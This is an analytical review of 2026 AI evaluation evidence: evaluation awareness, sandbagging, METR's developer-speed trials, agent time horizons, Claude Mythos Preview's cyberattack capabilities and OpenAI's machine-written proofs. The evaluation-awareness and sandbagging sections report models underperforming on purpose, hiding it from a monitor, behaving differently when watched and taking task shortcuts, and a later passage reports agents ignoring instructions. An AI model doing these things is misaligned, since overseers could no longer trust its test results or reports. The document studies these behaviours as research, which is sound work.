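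Anthropic now also looks for awareness that a model doesn't voice. A model with tools for reading internal activity examines each audit, and a judge decides whether recognizing a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. Neither figure is comparable with the 13% for Sonnet 4.5, which counted written remarks and refusals. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, since the suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5 were at least an attempt to answer this.

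Awareness of being tested can make a model's behaviour look worse as well as better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models heeded warnings in a test and in similar real cases. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they worked out what the test was about, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. The real cases were only roughly matched to the test, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

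Telling a model that it may be monitored can also change what it does. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli reports an experiment in which ten mostly older models had to choose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. When told that someone might monitor their answers, they followed the rule about 5 to 50 percentage points more often, depending on the model.

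### What is known about capability scores

Nearly all of this evidence concerns behaviour. The few findings on capability are mostly reassuring. When Anthropic checked a small sample of Sonnet 4.5's results on tests of dangerous capabilities, it found no sign of deception or awareness of being tested. That agrees with the zero OpenAI measured for o3, but neither result rules out awareness that the model doesn't mention.

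Sonnet 4.5 sandbagged when Apollo Research hinted that a high score would lead to the removal of its knowledge. It also showed some skill at hiding sandbagging when Anthropic told it to imitate a weaker model on a programming task while another model monitored it for suspicious behavior. Sonnet 4.5 cut its performance by more than a third, to below the level of Claude Opus 4, without raising much more suspicion. It managed this only when the monitor could not see its reasoning; otherwise, it was no better than earlier models at sandbagging undetected.

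Awareness of being tested can also change a model's capability score by changing how often it cheats. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it into a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, the rate only fell from 57% to 53%. If this holds more widely, a model that knows it is being tested could cheat less and so get a lower but more accurate score. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

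Recognising a test might instead help a model find the answers. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a web search test, from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more problems that the model had solved in an unintended way. The change is too small to matter for most purposes, but Anthropic also referred readers to a separate post about evaluation awareness on that benchmark.

### Whether written remarks reveal what a model recognises

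Most of these figures count only what a model writes, so they may miss a lot of what it recognises but leaves unsaid. In the honeypot with the incriminating files, Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned a test, yet suppressing its recognition of one changed what it did. On a test about falsifying records, OpenAI found that metagaming fell from 54.9% in a version of o3 from late in capability training to 2.7% in the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest or to leave the grader out of its written reasoning.

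Heidari and colleagues looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in six smaller models that anyone can download, using the same sort of internal pattern as Anthropic. Given one test question and one message from a real user, the pattern at the best point in each model identified the test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The pattern was also poor at predicting which questions would draw a remark about being tested, with a correlation below 0.19, about what a random pattern would give.

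The internal measure may overcount. Test questions differ from real messages in style and format, so a pattern that separates them doesn't necessarily mean the model knows it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures across 37 open models and found that only 1 of 15 pairs of measures was significantly correlated. The behavioural measure mostly tracked the benchmark's format.

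Models also sometimes write that they are being tested when they are not. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of actual tests, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. A model that writes this whenever a situation seems odd will often be right in an evaluation, because evaluations contain many odd situations.

### Whether sandbagging matters outside these experiments

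The tests that produced sandbagging gave the model a reason to underperform. Hardly any ordinary benchmarks include a warning that the model will lose its skills if it scores well, so o3's 10.8% is not an estimate of how often models underperform on SWE-bench or a mathematics exam. Developers also have a strong incentive to train models to score well on such tests.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are a harder case. Developers' public safety policies tie a model's release to the results of these tests, and a model could have read about the policies in training. The threat in the o3 experiment is therefore close to the truth, and a future model might deliberately do badly on the tests without being told about the threat. There is no good evidence that a released model has done this, but a successful attempt would leave little evidence.

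Brief training can reveal hidden abilities that better prompts can't. A sandbagging model still has the ability it hides, so evaluators can train it on correct answers to similar questions and test it again. If a few hundred examples raise its score from 30% to 75% in a subject that normally takes far more training to learn, the model probably had most of the knowledge already. A smaller gain would be ambiguous, because the examples may have taught it something new. Evaluators also need permission to retrain the model, which outside testers may not have, and correct answers, which exist for exam questions but not for open research problems.

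## METR's developer trial: felt speed and measured speed

Many programmers are sure from experience that AI makes them faster. METR tested this impression in a randomised trial in 2025. The developers who took part believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased that time by 19%.

### How the trial worked

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code each. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

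Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models between February and June 2025. Developers reported how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for afterwards, and usually recorded their screens. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden.

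METR defines the effect as a change in time:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the answers come to:

| | Change in time | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
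| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The raw times differed by 34%. Judging by the developers' own forecasts, the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

The confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%, so AI may have made almost no difference to these developers. A 20% saving is much harder to reconcile with the data. The trial is therefore better evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect than that AI slowed them down.

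### Why the developers misjudged their speed

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it). They could tell a long task from a short one, but they misjudged how AI would change the time a task took. One reason may be that a developer does each task only once, so someone who fixes a bug in 70 minutes with AI never finds out that it would have taken 60 minutes without it.

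The screen recordings suggest another reason. METR labelled what developers were doing in 74 of them. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing the AI's output. They also spent somewhat more time idle. Programmers are most likely to think of writing code as the work, so they can easily notice when that part shrinks and overlook the time they spend on the rest.

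Work with AI can also feel easier without being faster. If Ana, the learner driver, takes side streets, she may feel that she saved time because she never stopped at a light, even if the main road would have been quicker. Some developers said that AI made the work less effortful, though Becker and colleagues could not establish how much this contributed to the slowdown.

AI was optional in the trial, so developers who knew when it would help could have used it only then and been at least as fast as without it. In the recordings, they used it on 83.6% of the tasks where it was allowed. Becker and colleagues list excessive optimism about AI among five likely causes of the slowdown. Developers may therefore have overestimated AI while they worked, as well as afterwards, and lost some time because of it.

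### How far the result applies

It is hard for AI to speed up experts working on code they know well, because they need little help and know things nobody has written down. The slowdown was larger on tasks developers knew better, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with AI saving a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

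Earlier experiments had found such savings. Two that Becker and colleagues cite found that working time fell by 56% and 21%, but both used artificial tasks. In one, programmers wrote a very basic web server, which is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of the code that AI models were trained on.

Lack of practice is a weaker objection. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the others, and METR found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. With only 16 developers, though, comparisons between subgroups are unreliable. Developers who relied heavily on AI may also have been less willing to take part.

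The most important objection today is that the tools are old. Even during the trial, METR had early evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix by themselves, though they left out documentation and tests. Becker and colleagues warned that better models might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects. The 19% figure measures the effect of tools that are more than a year out of date in late 2026.

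### The follow-up, and the people who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). Across more than 800 tasks, the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

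These numbers are easy to misread because METR writes "a speedup of -18%" to mean 18% less time. The estimate for the original developers went from 19% more time in the first study to 18% less in the follow-up, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, states that it was essentially unchanged.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer held back tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

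Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each without AI but two hours each with it. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will measure no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some developers ran an AI agent on one task while they worked on another, and could not say how long each had taken.

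METR thinks these problems probably make the savings look smaller than they are, and that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026. But it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* concludes that controlled measurement has become nearly impossible. METR doesn't go that far, and lists several designs that might still work, such as shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving every developer the same tasks. Assigning the tasks would stop developers from holding back those where AI helps most, but the tasks would again be less like their real work.

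### What people reported in 2026

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI to answer a question. According to O'Reilly, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and they reported a 50% increase in productivity. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and, depending on the wording of the question, between 1.4 and 2 times for value.

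Speed and value differ because AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of the ten it would take by hand. That makes the task ten times as fast, but she would never have built the display without AI, and it may hardly matter to the project. METR thinks people tend to answer in terms of speed even when asked about value.

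Looking back, the typical respondent thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. That was in the middle of the first trial, when AI was probably slowing experienced developers down. The survey covered different people and measured a different quantity, so this doesn't prove the respondents were wrong, but it is a reason to be cautious about their memory.

METR found other reasons to doubt the survey answers. Its own staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower answers than any other group, either because they had learned to correct for overestimation or because they corrected too much. Seven respondents answered ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was also far from random.

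In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their gain much higher, at about 12 times, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Staff could still have given such a high figure honestly. METR (2026) also examined records of how seven of its own technical staff had used the coding agent Claude Code in January, and estimated that it had cut the time their tasks took by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The high values may partly come from running several agents at once. The estimates cover only tasks for which people chose to use the agent, and METR's analyst regarded them as a rough upper limit on the true gain in productivity.

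OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median respondent would trade 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports. These answers show that researchers value the agents highly, but the choices were hypothetical and the answers can't be converted into a speed.

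### Why one person's speed-up is not a company's

Even if an engineer really does some tasks 12 times as fast, the company gains much less, because those tasks are only part of the work. A formula known as Amdahl's law gives the overall gain:

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of working time that AI speeds up, and s is how much faster that part becomes. If programming takes 40% of an engineer's time and becomes 12 times as fast, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.6 + 0.033), or about 1.6 times. Even if programming took no time at all, the speedup would be less than 1.7 times. For the company to work 12 times as fast, every necessary activity would have to become 12 times as fast, including meetings, decisions and waiting for experiments to finish.

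Faster programming can also make more work for colleagues. Most teams submit a change to a program as a pull request, which someone else reviews before it becomes part of the program. The software company Faros AI collected data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. *Vibe Coding* reports that individual gains persisted up to May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and serious failures per pull request all grew several times faster than the gains did.

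Computing power also limits AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post that the November update builds on, reports that the number of experiments per researcher at the company reached a record in August 2026. But OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown a lot, so AI agents don't explain the whole increase. The company also expects its researchers to spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

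AI can remove some of these bottlenecks too. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments. Fewer people came in 2026, and one team stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements. OpenAI's staff report that coding agents are very good at fixing such problems, which may explain the drop. A company's gain can therefore be larger than an estimate based on programming alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses METR's estimate that progress in Anthropic's models had become about twice as fast. That is far below 12 times, although the two numbers measure different things and AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

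Counting code is also an unreliable way to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. Becker and colleagues cite field studies in which AI raised measures such as lines of code or the number of pull requests by 14% to 51%. But programmers can write the same function in more lines, or split one change into three pull requests. In METR's first trial, when developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, yet they took longer to finish.

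### Naam's comparison of METR's chart with real work

By November 2026, AI companies had published data on how often agents succeed at the tasks their own researchers give them. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that these data contradict METR's chart of time horizons. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The horizons he derives from general benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

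OpenAI's own summary gives no 80% horizon. It reports how often agents finished tasks on their own, by the time a person would need. The curve METR uses can turn those rates into approximate horizons, if a typical task in the two bands takes about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes:

| OpenAI's researcher tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
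| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Approximate 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Approximate 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October value for 80% agrees only roughly with Naam's. It is extrapolated from much longer tasks, and Naam had adjusted his figure upwards to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Still, his claim that the horizon at OpenAI is far shorter than METR's holds up, since METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, about 18 times the value in the table.

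Naam's factor of 33 is less secure. It implies an 80% horizon of almost nine hours, which he gets by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons. METR has not measured an 80% horizon that long for any model. The longest on the METR chart he shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The newest models would probably have a longer horizon than Mythos Preview, so the true factor may be between 15 and 33.

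Much of the remaining difference could come from how the two sources measure human time. METR's times are for generalists, who METR estimates may take up to ten times as long as specialists. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, a 16-minute task at OpenAI might take METR's programmers over two and a half hours. Naam acknowledges this but replies that his gaps are much larger than tenfold. That is true of his factors of 33 and 41, but if specialists really were ten times as fast, that would explain most of a factor of 15.

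The two sources also define success differently. METR's tasks come with full instructions, and a program checks the result. At OpenAI, an AI system reads the record of a session and judges whether the agent succeeded. The analysis in the September post left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. OpenAI's November figures are for tasks that agents complete on their own, but in the months before September, more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. A researcher who gets a good result after correcting an agent once may be satisfied, even though the agent did not do the task on its own.

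Many requests were never meant to be complete either. Someone who works with an agent all day may type half an instruction, look at the result and then explain the rest. Such requests lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 10% of requests are impossible to fulfil as written. The agent then has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as flat as the one for October, the impossible requests shorten the 80% horizon by almost two thirds and the 50% horizon by less than a third. If 20% of requests were impossible, the success rate couldn't exceed 80% however short the task. Naam's adjustment is meant to deal with this, and he reports that it doesn't change his overall conclusions, but the right size of the adjustment is uncertain.

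Naam also argues that real-world progress is much slower than METR's chart suggests. The table supports him at 80% success, where the horizon rose from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months. At 50% success, the horizon more than doubled over the same period, a doubling every five months compared with METR's 3.6. Progress on OpenAI's tasks therefore looks somewhat slower than on METR's at 50% success, and almost absent at 80%.

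The rise in success rates may not be entirely due to better models. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The effect could be large, because success varies widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring a training run, but on only 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of both, the overall rate would be 52%. If three quarters of the tasks were of the harder kind, the same agents would succeed on under 39%. Between August and October, the rate was 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The overall rate would understate progress if researchers handed over harder work as they came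 to trust the agents, and overstate it if they learned which tasks to avoid.

Google's data are less informative about progress because, as Naam mentions, they cover only one period.

Naam is right that nobody should use METR's chart to judge how long a task a researcher can give a model without supervising it. But his claim that the chart is wrong about the real world is too strong, because much of the gap may come from different units and definitions. Settling the question would require running the same models on both kinds of task and measuring human time and success the same way.

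Open-ended research resembles a benchmark even less. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They also ignored explicit instructions, including limits on length, and left more than half of their budget for AI model use unspent. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers they were judging and may have preferred their own approach. But the unspent budget and ignored length limits are failures regardless of a reviewer's taste.

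### Capability and reliability at work

Two very different systems can both have a success rate of 50%. One always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest. The other can solve every task, but only on half of its attempts, which makes it the more capable of the two. An employer could learn which tasks the first system solves and rely on it for those. With the second, the employer would have to check every result and could try again when one was wrong. To tell the two systems apart, testers have to run each task many times and report how much the results vary.

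Marcus considers 50% too low a standard, but a higher one still wouldn't distinguish between the two systems or account for how serious a mistake is. TechRadar notes that OpenAI's researchers have to supervise agents closely because work that looks finished may contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

How reliable an agent has to be depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose that a person would need time T for a task, that explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes time c, and that the agent succeeds with probability p. If the agent fails, the person does the task by hand. The average time is then

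average time = c + (1 − p) × T

and delegating saves time only if p is greater than c / T. At OpenAI's October rate of 35% for long tasks, a researcher who hands over a six-hour task comes out ahead if the explaining and checking take less than about two hours. An agent far below 80% success can therefore be well worth using when a mistake is easy to spot. If checking takes almost as long as the task, as it may for a subtle change in a large program, even a success rate of 80% saves little. The formula also assumes that the person catches every failure. An undetected error in a program that thousands of people use may cost far more than the hours the agent saved.

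## Claude Mythos Preview and an unreleased mathematics model: judging systems outsiders cannot use

A developer tests a new model during and after training, so its staff know what the model can do long before the public can try it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During those seven months, which included the launch of ChatGPT, the public judged AI by weaker models. On his blog in 2025, the programmer Simon Willison quoted an OpenAI researcher who wrote that people at the leading developers usually know what the best models can do "months before anyone else".

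A developer can also announce a model, or publish its results, without releasing it to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations. In September and October OpenAI published mathematical proofs by a model that the public still could not use at the end of November. In both cases outsiders knew that a more capable system existed but had to judge it from reports by its developer and a few others.

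### What outsiders knew about Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model. The company was most worried about computer security. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Anthropic's Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could not only find weaknesses in programs but also turn them into working attacks, which is a separate skill, and could combine several weaknesses into a complete attack. This was one of the main reasons Anthropic did not release the model to everyone. Instead, selected organisations used it to find and repair weaknesses in important software through a programme called Project Glasswing, which Anthropic supported with up to $100 million in credits.

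To judge Claude Mythos Preview, outsiders had Anthropic's account, reports from its partners, and a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's account included scores that nobody without access to the model could reproduce. On CyberGym, which asks models to trigger known weaknesses in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses a later figure of 74% for Opus 4.6, taken from Anthropic's next safety report. If the score for Mythos Preview needs no similar correction, its lead shrinks from 16.5 points to about 9.

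The partners used the model on their own software. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new kinds of weakness. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of simulated attacks in under three weeks, but it was also using models from OpenAI. Neither statement shows how much better Mythos Preview was than the next-best model given the same time and money.

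The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had completed it. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of completed steps is more informative. It was 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6.

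The network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say how the model would perform against good defences. The model failed to complete a second network, built to test attacks on industrial equipment. That failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack such equipment, because it got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems.

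A month later AISI tested a newer version, which completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three to six on the first network could be chance, but no model had completed the second before. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's partners had been using this newer version since 7 April. AISI's first test therefore seems to have measured a weaker model than the partners had, though both had the same name.

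### The sceptical case

Anthropic stood to gain commercially if people found Mythos Preview frightening. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, compared the launch to selling bomb shelters to people one is about to bomb. Gary Marcus thought the panic over the model's time horizon was misplaced. Other sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several security benchmarks and had been released to the public without causing a catastrophe.

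Epoch AI checked the trend in computer security by combining about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds attacks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of where the trend since early 2025 would have put it, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months. Because the two intervals overlap, the evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend is stronger than the evidence that it was ahead of GPT-5.5. Even with a seven-month lead, models on the old trend would have reached the same level before the end of 2026.

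Epoch AI also explains that the two models had seemed equal because some people had compared GPT-5.5 with the earlier version of Mythos Preview and others had used nearly saturated benchmarks. The lack of a catastrophe shows little about capability, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users.

A more serious objection is that weaker models can find the same flaws. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found, but recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 parts is flawed. A weak model may recognise the flaw 90% of the time when shown the right part, but also raise a false alarm on 5% of the sound parts. If it searched the whole program, people would have to check about 500 false alarms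 to find one real flaw. A fair comparison would have both models search the whole program on the same budget, and would count the false alarms.

Programmers had already used several AI tools to search the code of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI was already very good at finding weaknesses. The result is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, because even an excellent tool would find little if few weaknesses remained.

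Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious weaknesses reported in May was 262% above the 2025 average. The rise could reflect a leap in capability, but Project Glasswing also paid for far more searching than before. Separating the two causes would require giving an older model the same budget and the same code. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at building attacks, while its advantage in finding weaknesses may lie mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. This evidence supports the sceptics' doubts about a leap in both skills, but not the view that the whole story was marketing.

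### Proofs that anyone can check

A mathematical proof is easier to judge from outside, because an expert can check it without using the model that wrote it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results on open problems (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). A month earlier, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* had presented a proof that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. Whether they can is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

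OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean guarantees that the steps prove the statement someone typed in, but not that this statement is the one mathematicians care about. If the typed version of a problem leaves out a condition or adds one, the computer may certify a correct proof of a much easier theorem. People still have to compare the typed version with the original problem, but that may mean reading ten lines instead of 200 pages.

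*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. One of the most important results is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis implies that none of these zeros has a real part above 1/2, and the model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the computer check. This is strong evidence that the theorem is true.

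People can know that a theorem is true without understanding its proof. The manuscripts include a proof, checked with the software Lean, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that computers can't solve even approximately in reasonable time. A day after publication, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the text unclear and partly senseless.

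A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the proof in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

Results without a Lean proof are less certain. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publication because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the errors itself, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that outside experts found them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some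 to contain errors that may be serious.

Experts need time to work through so much material. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, found seven relevant, and noted that only one of those had a Lean proof. News reports also overstated how much others had checked. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said that an advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results, but according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the group had not endorsed them.

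OpenAI made a later result harder to check. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Proving this is the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI gave the proof to five physicists of its choice, who accepted it on 10 November after comparing the Lean statement with the problem. The physicists published about a million lines of Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they did not claim to understand fully. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the advisory group had recommended that AI companies not choose particular people for early access, because this can bias the selection and give a result the prestige of the people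 chosen.

### Attempts, cost and human help

Correct proofs show that OpenAI's system can solve hard problems, but to judge how capable it is, outsiders also need to know how often it failed, what it cost and what help it had. Similarly, if a driving school publishes a film of Ana parking perfectly, viewers can see that she parked, but not how many attempts the school filmed or whether an instructor told her when to turn the wheel.

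OpenAI did say that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The success rate depends on what counts as a success:

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published group of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| A complete solution, as OpenAI claims | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

Even the lowest figure is remarkable for problems that mathematicians had not solved. But OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so the model may have solved more. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier announcement gave a rate of 45%, and without a list of the failed problems nobody can tell whether that set was easier. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the problems itself. If so, it may have favoured problems it was likely to solve.

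The stated cost has the same gap because it leaves out failed attempts. OpenAI says that the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive service for individuals, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts took as long, all 4,000 problems needed about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per published result. Each result would then cost about $1,100 to $11,000. The hours spent on failures are unknown, so the real cost could be lower or higher.

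Some of the best results were not typical. The zeta function proof and one other did not follow the standard procedure, and people edited the zeta paper to make it more readable, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The Navier–Stokes proof took up to 10,000 copies of the model working at once for 88 hours and cost millions of dollars, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). It would be a mistake to assume that these famous results cost the same as the average one.

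Human help can also reach a model through its training data. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on problems close to Navier–Stokes for nearly a year, and had kept drafts in OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see this work before the two mathematicians published it, but the company can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Outsiders cannot tell whether this mattered.

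OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every October paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, but it published the prompts for only ten of the results. In Engadget's report, Sutherland advises treating the claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work.

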